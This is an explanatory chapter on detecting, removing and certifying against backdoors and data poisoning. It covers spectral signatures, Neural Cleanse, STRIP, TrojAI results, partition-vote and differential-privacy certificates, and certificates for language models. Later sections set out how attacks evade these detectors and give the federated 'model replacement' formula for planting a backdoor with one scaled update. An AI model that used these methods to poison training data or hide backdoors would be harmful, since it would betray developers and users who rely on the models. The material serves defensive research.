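Strong augmentation and noisy training make it harder to plant a backdoor, but a developer can't use them to check whether a dataset or network already contains one. Researchers began publishing methods for detecting backdoors in 2018. The methods a defender can use depend on what the defender has access to. A marketplace that trains its own knife filter can inspect the training photos, while one that buys a finished filter has only the network and perhaps a few hundred photos of its own. Whoever runs the filter can also examine each photo as a seller uploads it.

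### With the training data

Filters that delete unusual inputs work badly against backdoors, because a small trigger hardly changes an image's pixels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead looked at the features that the trained network computes. Training amplifies the trigger because it strongly predicts the attacker's label, so in feature space the poisoned images end up some distance from the clean images with the same label.

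Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the feature vector R(x) of every image x and subtract the class average, R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which these vectors vary most. (In the terms of linear algebra, it is the top singular vector of the matrix they form.)
4. Give each image the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
5. Delete the highest-scoring images in each class, 1.5 times as many as the most poison the defender expects, and retrain from scratch.

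Suppose 5% of the photos labelled "other" are poisoned. The clean and the poisoned photos each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 12 units apart. Along the line between the centres, the variance of the whole class is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12², or about 7.8. It is 1 in every direction at right angles to the line, so v points along the line. The class average lies 0.6 units from the clean centre. A photo at the clean centre scores 0.6², or about 0.4, and a clean photo three units from that centre, on the side away from the poisoned photos, scores only about 13. A typical poisoned photo scores 11.4², or about 130.

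Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates clean and poisoned images if the squared distance between the centres of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The centres must be about 11 standard deviations apart for 5% poison and about 24 for 1%. The constants are loose, but the guarantee requires greater separation when the poisoned share is smaller.

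The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with a trigger as small as one pixel. In their main results, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images. After deletion and retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92–93%, even though the procedure deletes images from all ten classes, 3,750 in total when the defender expects 250 poisoned images.

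The method found strong backdoors more reliably than weak ones. It removed all the poisoned images in every main experiment where the attack success rate was above 95%. In the experiment with the 74% rate, it missed 57 of the 250, too few to restore the backdoor. The method also worked on a more varied class. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into "pets", it removed all the poisoned cars labelled as pets.

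Activation clustering uses the same separation differently. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the outputs of the last hidden layer for each class, compress them to a few dimensions and divide them into two clusters. In their tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones.

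The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. A clean class tends to divide into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned one has a small, distinct cluster. A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the images that were left out. If the new network classifies most of the cluster's "speed limit" images as stop signs, they are probably poison. A person can also look at the average image of each cluster. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image, may not produce well-separated features.

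### With only the model

A customer who buys a network can search it for a trigger without seeing the poisoned images. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) started from the observation that a backdoor reduces the number of pixels that must be changed to produce its target label. Getting a network to classify every picture as a "7" normally requires changing a lot of pixels, but if the network has a backdoor for "7", it requires changing only as many as the trigger covers.

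For each label in turn, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to nearly all of a set of clean images. A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The patched image is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, so a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it. Gradient steps adjust m and Δ to minimize

(loss for the chosen label on the patched images) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

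The sum of the mask values measures the patch's size, and the method adjusts λ so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

The defender then checks whether any label has an unusually small patch. Suppose the median size is about 100 and the median distance from that figure is 10. If one label needs a patch of only 30, its anomaly index is

|30 − 100| / (1.4826 × 10) = 4.7

The constant 1.4826 converts a median deviation into a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, and this label's index would be well above that threshold. They use medians because one or two tiny patches hardly change a median.

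Neural Cleanse was tested on six backdoored networks. Four were made for the tests with the BadNets method, and the other two were face recognition networks that Liu and colleagues had altered without the training data. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a network that recognises 1,283 people, and one in another network. Searching all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping the search early for unpromising labels cut that to 1.3 hours.

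The reconstructed patches for the four BadNets networks resembled the original triggers and appeared in the same place. For the other two networks, the patches were much smaller and in different places. One original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a patch of size 311 that had the same effect. The search therefore finds a trigger that works, but it may not be the one the attacker chose.

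A working trigger is enough to remove the backdoor by "unlearning". The defender takes a tenth of the clean training data, stamps the reconstructed patch on a fifth of those images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the classifier on the whole sample for one pass.

| Network | Attack success before | After retraining on clean images only | After unlearning | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning |
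|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, square trigger | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

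Retraining on clean images hardly affected the BadNets backdoors but nearly eliminated the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that those two depend on a few specially tuned neurons, which a little retraining can disturb.

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, tries to remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. Gu and colleagues had seen that some neurons in a backdoored network respond only to the trigger, so fine-pruning removes the neurons least active on clean images until accuracy on a trusted test set has fallen by a set amount, then retrains the remaining network. It assumes that the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their traffic sign network, accuracy fell quickly.

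Their own version of pruning, which uses the reconstructed trigger to choose neurons, ran into the same problem in the network for 1,283 faces. The layer they pruned had only 160 neurons, many of which were used for both normal classification and the backdoor. Cutting the attack success rate to 1.6% reduced clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning an earlier layer worked much better, reducing clean accuracy by less than one point, but a defender would have to find the right layer by trial and error.

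### With the incoming images

An operator who can't repair a network can try to reject triggered inputs. One well-known method, STRIP, superimposes other images on the input and measures the entropy of the network's predictions, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If the network divides its confidence equally among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If it puts 99% on one class and 1% on another, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Blending a clean photo of a knife with photos of a cushion, a lamp and a shoe in turn should make the network's predictions less certain, so the entropy should be high. If the knife has a sticker that triggers a backdoor, the network may confidently predict "other" for every blend, which gives low entropy.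 STRIP assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture, so it detects a backdoor by its strength. A backdoor that works only on one class of image should be harder to detect, because blending can also obscure the class.

Wang and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to build a different filter, which rejects an image if the neurons associated with the trigger are unusually active. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images for the four BadNets networks. For the two networks altered by Liu and colleagues, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, because the reconstructed triggers activated somewhat different neurons from the originals.

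### Backdoors that violate the assumptions

Tran and colleagues thought spectral signatures would be a barrier for attackers, who would have to stop training from producing them. Within a year, Tan and Shokri had found a way to do this. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) assumes an attacker who controls the training, as a dishonest cloud supplier would. The attacker trains the network both to respond to the trigger and to produce similar hidden-layer features for triggered and clean images. This removes the difference that defences rely on when they cluster or separate the features.

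That left open whether someone who only contributes data could do the same. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean features separate under a wide range of earlier attacks, but presented data poisoning attacks that work without this separation. The features separate because the trigger is such a strong and consistent clue to the label. The new attacks weaken the link between trigger and label during training while keeping the success rate high.

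Clean-label attacks can break the assumption too. The hidden-trigger attack, in which ordinary-looking images have the features of stamped ones, puts the poison close to legitimate images of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Even with the poisoned class known in advance and 135 images flagged, the method found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes. Picking 135 at random would have found about 17.

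Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that few labels are infected, and that the trigger works on images of every class. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. A white square that size is conspicuous, but a faint pattern is less so. Detection also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because small patches were then no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed every trigger, so a cautious customer could make the model unlearn all of them without knowing which labels were infected. This reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8% even when every label had a backdoor.

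Finding a backdoor that affects only one source class, like the sticker that made a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs, requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. This pairwise search worked in a small test on digits.

The search also relies on gradient steps reaching the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that backdoored networks often respond similarly to slightly altered versions of the trigger, so the search can succeed by getting close. An attack called GRASP narrows the range of altered triggers that work. It evaded detection by gradient-based searches, and its backdoor was no easier to remove by other methods.

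### Whether a general test is possible

Adaptive attacks defeat particular defences, and a better defence might follow. Two theoretical arguments suggest that no defence can catch every backdoor.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) argues that detecting backdoored examples is not a well-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. Suppose two marketplaces train filters on identical sets of photos. In one set, 250 photos come from a cushion maker that puts a yellow sticker on everything it sells. In the other, an attacker uploaded the same 250 photos to plant a backdoor. The trained filters are identical too, so no test of the data or the filters can reveal which marketplace was attacked. Kearns and Li's proof about malicious examples also used two situations that produce the same data.

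Every defence therefore assumes something about what backdoors or natural data look like, whether or not its inventors say so. The argument is strongest for clean-label attacks. It is weaker when the poison consists of knives labelled "other", because a person who looks at the photos has information that the dataset alone doesn't contain.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural features that behave like triggers in networks that nobody had attacked. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images containing these features from clean sets. In nine of TrojAI's first twelve rounds of tests, which covered text as well as images, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half the teams. These models had often received more adversarial training, which is training on adversarial examples to make a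 model resist them.

TrojAI's evaluators, however, computed small patches to fool traffic sign classifiers and found that these natural weaknesses were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. A tool called Ex-Ray tries to tell the two apart. When a search finds a patch that turns class A into class B, Ex-Ray checks whether the patch merely adds features that normally distinguish B from A, and if so, treats it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. For a customer, a natural weakness may still be worth fixing, since an attacker who finds it can use it.

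The second argument comes from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model and leave it "computationally indistinguishable" from one without a backdoor, meaning that no test that runs in a feasible time can tell the two apart noticeably better than guessing.

The result applies only if the attacker trains the model, so it covers a dishonest supplier but not someone who uploads a few photos. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, which is standard in cryptography but unproven. In the most general version, the backdoor is hidden only from a tester who can query the model but not look inside it. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A stronger version stays hidden even from a tester who inspects the weights and the training data,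 but the proof covers only certain simple networks that use random features. In that version, the attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random numbers.

A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this for some tasks by never showing the model the input that the user cares about. Suppose the correct answer for x is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101, and the user suspects that the model has a backdoor at x = 20. The user picks a random number, say 57, and asks the model about 77 and 57. The correct answers are 29 and 70. Subtracting gives −41, and adding 101 gives 60, which is 3 × 20. Each question on its own is a random number, so the attacker can't arrange for it to be the trigger. If the model answers 99% of random inputs correctly, this procedure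 is right at least 98% of the time for every x, and repeating it with new random numbers makes it more reliable.

The method needs no access to the model's weights and works whatever the attacker did to them. But it requires that the correct answer for one input can be calculated from the correct answers for random other inputs, as it can here because 3(x + r) − 3r = 3x. Nobody knows of a comparable rule that would let a marketplace use the labels of random other photos to work out whether a particular photo shows a knife.

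### TrojAI and recent benchmarks

Most detection papers test a method on a few networks that its inventors backdoored themselves. TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, was a larger and more independent test. In each round, teams received clean and backdoored models to practise on, then submitted detection software, which evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen.

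Reese and colleagues concluded that searching for triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, was probably the most successful approach. The best trigger searches had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93 in the five image classification rounds. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other main approach, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is faster but became less effective as models grew.

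Even a good detector would be hard to rely on where backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloadable networks have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. It would flag 9 backdoored networks and 99 clean ones.

The teams could also tune their detectors on many known examples of the same kind, an advantage that an ordinary customer lacks. Some detectors did badly outside the conditions they had been tuned for. One team's software did well on the models in the third round but poorly on those in the second and fourth, although another team's became more general from round to round. The detectors also had to check each object detection model, which locates objects as well as classifying them, within 10 minutes. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours. The team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts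 met the limit by concentrating the search on the most promising classes and parts of the image.

Later rounds tested removal. The evaluators used a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack success rate that a method eliminates by the share of clean accuracy that it preserves. A method that cuts the success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, only the second factor counts. One team, from the research institute SRI, compared three methods on traffic sign classifiers:

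| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the network's internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The report's text gives the last fidelity score as 0.94.) The pruning method did the most harm to clean models. The other two use an extra network that SRI trained on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, so they also need many examples. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

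Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found inconsistent experimental set-ups, measures of success and threat models. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five common attacks, three image datasets and four network designs. The defences' performance varied substantially with the set-up, so a good result on one dataset and network is weak evidence that a defence will work on another.

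New attacks still get past older defences. *IU* (2026) presents a backdoor with an imperceptible trigger that can target many classes. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a method that retrains the network with a cleaned copy as its teacher mostly reduced its success rate by less than 5%. STRIP and the other detectors tested also did poorly. The paper covers only its own attack, but that attack combines two features that Wang and colleagues identified as difficult in 2019: a trigger that need not be a small patch and a large number of infected labels.

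## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

The backdoor defences described so far all assume something about what poisoned examples look like, and attackers have found ways to violate those assumptions. A certified defence assumes only a limit on how many training examples the attacker changes. It gives each prediction a certificate, which is a number r such that adding or removing any r or fewer training examples would not change the prediction.

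If the knife filter labels a photo "knife" with a certificate of 9, no set of nine uploads could have changed that label. The label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound for filtered data, by contrast, limited only the average loss.

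*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presented the first certificates for individual predictions, covering label-flipping attacks on linear classifiers. A method published a few months later also covers added and removed training examples, and works with deep networks.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a procedure (DPA for short) with three steps:

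1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends on that example alone. For images, they add up the pixel values. Divide the hash by k, the chosen number of parts, and use the remainder to assign the example to a part.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the examples first and fix the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.
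3. To classify an input, let all k models vote and return the class with the most votes. A tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

An inserted example lands in only one part. The other parts don't change, so neither do their models or votes. For this to hold, the hash must depend only on the example. If developers instead put the first 50 uploads in one part, the next 50 in another and so on, one extra photo at the start would push a photo across every boundary and could change every model.

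Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photo, 620 for "knife" and 380 for "other". The proof assumes the worst, which is that each poisoned example takes full control of one model and that this model had been voting "knife". Each example then turns one "knife" vote into an "other" vote and narrows the gap of 240 by two. After 119 insertions the vote is 501 to 499. One more makes it 500 to 500, and the tie rule decides. The certificate is therefore 120 if "knife" wins ties and 119 if it doesn't. In general,

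r = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the original and inserting a new version, possibly in another part. The photo's label therefore survives 59 altered examples, or 60 if "knife" wins ties.

An attacker could adjust an image's pixel sum to steer it into a chosen part, but the certificate holds even if the attacker does this perfectly for every image. The developer doesn't need clean data to compute the certificate, because the proof compares any two training sets. If the developer's set already contains 119 poisoned insertions, an ensemble trained without them would have given the same answer. The certificate also applies to photos that contain a trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On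 Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this protects against backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool an unpoisoned model.

### What the guarantee costs

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so a larger guarantee requires more models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi's results show the effect. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

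| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 50 images, so the training set can be cut into many parts. CIFAR-10 is harder. A single network trained on all of it scored about 92% in Borgnia and colleagues' tests, though its design was different. In exchange for the lower accuracy, the defender gets a guarantee against nine changes, or 0.018% of the data. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier mostly used far more. Gradient matching altered 500 images. Even the checkerboard backdoor, which altered only 20, made 40 changes, because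 each altered image counts as two. That exceeds 25, the largest number of changes that 50 models can certify against.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, like the bribed labeller. Each model can then learn visual features from all the images and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and half the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly even with 392 flipped labels. It offers no guarantee against a seller who uploads poisoned photos.

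Wang and Feizi tried DPA on a larger problem, ImageNet at reduced resolution. A single network was right 52.5% of the time, three voting networks 35.9% and sixteen 18.3%. With sixteen networks, a prediction can be certified against at most eight changes to the training data. Training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network, because models that learn from less data can be smaller. Classifying 50,000 images took longer, 119 seconds instead of 15.

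In practice, the vote also weakens some attacks too large for the certificate to cover. Wang and Feizi stamped a black patch on 32 training images and changed their labels. The backdoor worked on 70% of triggered images against one network and 23% against a vote of sixteen, probably because each of the sixteen saw too few poisoned images to learn the trigger. With 384 poisoned images, it worked more than 97% of the time in both cases.

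### Getting more out of the votes

Later methods keep the split but count the votes more carefully. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, cut the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several models. A poisoned example then reaches more models, but the total number of models grows in proportion. The defender can also check how each affected group votes. Suppose a piece goes to four models, three of which vote for the leading class and one for the runner-up. Corrupting all four narrows the gap by six votes, not eight, because one already voted for the runner-up. On CIFAR-10 with ten changes to the training data, the method raised certified accuracy from 46.4% to 50.3%, but used 1,600 models instead of 50.

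*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the top two classes. Suppose 100 models cast 45 votes for "cat", 35 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. In the run-off, those 20 models choose between "cat" and "dog" according to the scores they gave each. If 15 prefer "cat", its lead grows from 10 votes to 20. The attacker can also try to eliminate "cat" in the first round or get a third class into the run-off, so the certificate has to cover all of these attacks.

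The run-off raises certified accuracy by up to about five percentage points without extra training, but slightly lowers clean accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of 27 points, from 19.9% to 47.6%, for CIFAR-10 with 20 changes. That version trains 32 models on each of 50 parts and averages their scores before the vote. The gain looks like an outlier, because the same method reached only 27.5% with 16 models per part, and on traffic signs going from 16 to 32 models made a difference of less than half a point.

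Better ways of counting votes may not improve these guarantees much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need less data.

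### Differential privacy

DPA limits an example's influence by leaving it out of the training data for most of the models. Differential privacy does so by adding randomness to training. Its original purpose was to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, by ensuring that the model reveals almost nothing about whether any one record was included. Such a model also can't depend much on any one poisoned example.

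A randomized learner M can produce different models from the same data D. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small extra allowance, here taken as zero. Let S be the set of models that would pass a particular knife photo. If clean training produces such a model 1% of the time and ε is 0.1, one poisoned example can raise the probability to at most 1.1%. Each further example multiplies this limit by e^0.1 again, so it reaches 2.7% with ten examples, 7.4% with 20 and 99% with 46. From 47 onwards the limit is above 100% and there is no guarantee. With ε = 1, the limit passes 100% at the fifth example.

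Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a bound for any attack whose goal can be written as minimizing a quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and one the attacker wants. If the learner is ε-differentially private and the quantity is never negative, changing k training examples can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. Halving it therefore takes at least ln(2)/ε examples, which is 7 when ε is 0.1. At the same ε, reducing it tenfold takes at least 24. If δ is above zero, the protection is weaker, and a limited number of examples may be enough to reduce the quantity to zero.

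Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private learners, and these attacks worked better as the number of poisoned examples grew. In one test, the attacker poisoned a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients so that the model trained on it favoured "normal" for ten patients with abnormal spines. The attacks did less damage than the bound allows, and the team could not tell whether the bound is too pessimistic or their attacks were too weak.

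As described earlier, differentially private training can weaken targeted attacks on neural networks, though it reduces accuracy. Backdoors seem harder to stop this way. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes previous experiments in which differential privacy did poorly against backdoors, and cites Jagielski and Oprea's argument that it is not in itself a defence against poisoning.

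Private training can also certify single predictions if the developer trains many models, each with fresh noise, and takes their majority vote. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of predicting "knife" and ε is 0.1. Poisoning k examples can raise the chance of any other prediction from 10% to at most 10% × e^(0.1k), which stays below half for up to 16 examples. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends such certificates to an attacker who both poisons the training data and makes a small change to the input. The method adds noise to both the training and the input, and combines the two guarantees. Unlike DPA's certificate, this one holds without assuming that the trigger is harmless to a clean model. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

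### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify than a class label because a language model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. Many changes to the text are also harmless, such as a reply that begins "To" instead of "You". *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

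Validity, meaning that poisoning can't make a harmful token win, is easier to guarantee than an unchanged output. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with 12 votes for one token, 6 for another and 2 for a harmful one. If ties go in the attacker's favour, the attacker must change three votes to make the runner-up win and five to make the harmful token win.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, and the certificates cover its wrong choices as well as its right ones. Running the 500 models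 one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Longer replies were harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences between replies into 20 parts and used it to train three models with one to four billion parameters. Under DPA, an attacker who changed one example could not alter roughly the first six tokens of an average reply. With nine changes, the guarantee covered less than one token. The ensembles did better against an actual attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models and less than 6% of the time against the ensembles.

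These certificates cover only the data used in fine-tuning and preference training, and the models are small by current standards. The method would be hard to apply to pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text or images. To tolerate 100,000 inserted poison examples in a billion (0.01%), a developer would have to train at least 200,000 models, each on about 5,000 examples.

Because all 500 tool-using models started from the same pretrained model, a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote. The proofs also assume that whoever trains the models follows the specified procedure. DPA requires a fixed hash and an honest training program, and differential privacy requires the trainer to add the noise. A dishonest cloud supplier like the one in the BadNets experiments could ignore these requirements and return 500 backdoored models that vote unanimously.

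## Backdooring a federated model with a single update

Certified defences depend on an honest trainer, but in federated learning, most of the training happens on strangers' devices, and the server can't check how they do it. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one device can plant a backdoor in the shared model by taking part in a single round of training.

### Averaging updates from many phones

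*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for data that people would rather not upload, such as everything they type on a phone. A keyboard app that suggests the next word is a natural use. No one has to label the data, because the word the user types next is the right answer.

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, each of whom trains a copy on their own data and sends back the change in the weights, called an update. The server then combines the updates by federated averaging. In a version of the formula that Bagdasaryan and colleagues use,

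G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here G is the current shared model, G′ is the next one, and Lᵢ is the model that participant i has trained. The sum runs over the m participants selected for the round, n is the total number of participants, and η controls how far each round moves the shared model. If η = n/m, the new model is the plain average of the m local models. With n = 100, m = 10 and η = 1, if all ten updates raise a weight by 0.5, that weight rises by 0.05 in the shared model. The original method also gives more influence to participants with more data.

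Federated learning is designed for participants whose data differ. A phone contains one person's photos and messages, and some people use their phones far more than others. McMahan and colleagues wanted to learn from this data because it differs from what is in public collections. But this variety can make honest updates look strange. In one test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the shared model was already 91% accurate, yet 28 of 100 honest participants at least once submitted a model that did no better than guessing.

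### What secure aggregation hides

A user's update can reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a network that has a separate weight for each word. Each weight changes only if the user has typed that word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, computes that sum without revealing the individual updates.

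In the simplest form of secure aggregation, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose phones A, B and C have the updates 5, 2 and 4, and all sums wrap around at 100. A and B agree on 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 30.

- A sends 5 + 37 + 81 = 123, which wraps around to 23.
- B sends 2 − 37 + 30 = −5, which wraps around to 95.
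- C sends 4 − 81 − 30 = −107, which wraps around to 93.

Each of these numbers looks random to the server. Their sum is 211, which wraps around to 11, the correct total. The full protocol does this for every weight and still works if up to a third of the phones drop out.

Bonawitz and colleagues wanted to protect users from a curious server and assumed that users follow the protocol honestly. If C enters 40 instead of 4, the total becomes 47. The server can't identify the phone responsible, or even detect that anything is wrong.

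### Model replacement

The simplest attack for someone who controls one phone, perhaps through malware, is to train on poisoned data and submit the result like any other participant. If the server divides each update by 100, the attack moves the shared model only a hundredth of the way towards the backdoored one, and training by honest participants soon undoes the change.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead worked out which update would turn the shared model into a model X of the attacker's choice. They set G′ equal to X in the averaging formula and solved for the attacker's submission, L̃:

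L̃ − G = (n/η)·(X − G) − (sum of the other participants' updates)

The attacker doesn't know the other updates but can ignore them when the shared model is close to convergence. By then the model has learned the patterns that participants have in common. The remaining updates mostly reflect individual habits, which pull in different directions and nearly cancel. That leaves

L̃ − G ≈ (n/η)·(X − G)

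The attack, called model replacement, therefore consists of training a backdoored model, subtracting the current shared model and multiplying the difference by n/η.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, n = 100 and η = 1. The weight is currently 3, and the attacker needs it to be 4 to install the backdoor. The attacker submits an update of 100, which the server divides by 100, raising the weight by 1. If the other nine updates add up to 0.6, they raise it by another 0.006. The new weight is 4.006, so the attacker has almost exactly replaced the model.

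An attacker who doesn't know n or η can increase the scaling factor each round and check whether the backdoor appears in the next shared model. The factor need not be exact. In a test where full replacement required a factor of 100, smaller factors also gave a high attack success rate, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, used model replacement to remove a shared model's resistance to adversarial examples rather than to plant a backdoor with a trigger. On one dataset, accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 43% to below 1%, while accuracy on clean inputs rose from 80.5% to 85%, so the model would have looked better in a routine accuracy check. The attacker in this test already had a non-resistant model to submit. Kim and colleagues considered this unrealistic,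 and then showed how a few colluding participants could make such a model from the shared one.

### Striped cars and pasta from Astoria

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on semantic backdoors, which need no change to the input. One makes an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Another makes a keyboard suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The user types the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's phone to activate the backdoor. The researchers argued that even one suggested word might change some users' opinion of a brand or a person.

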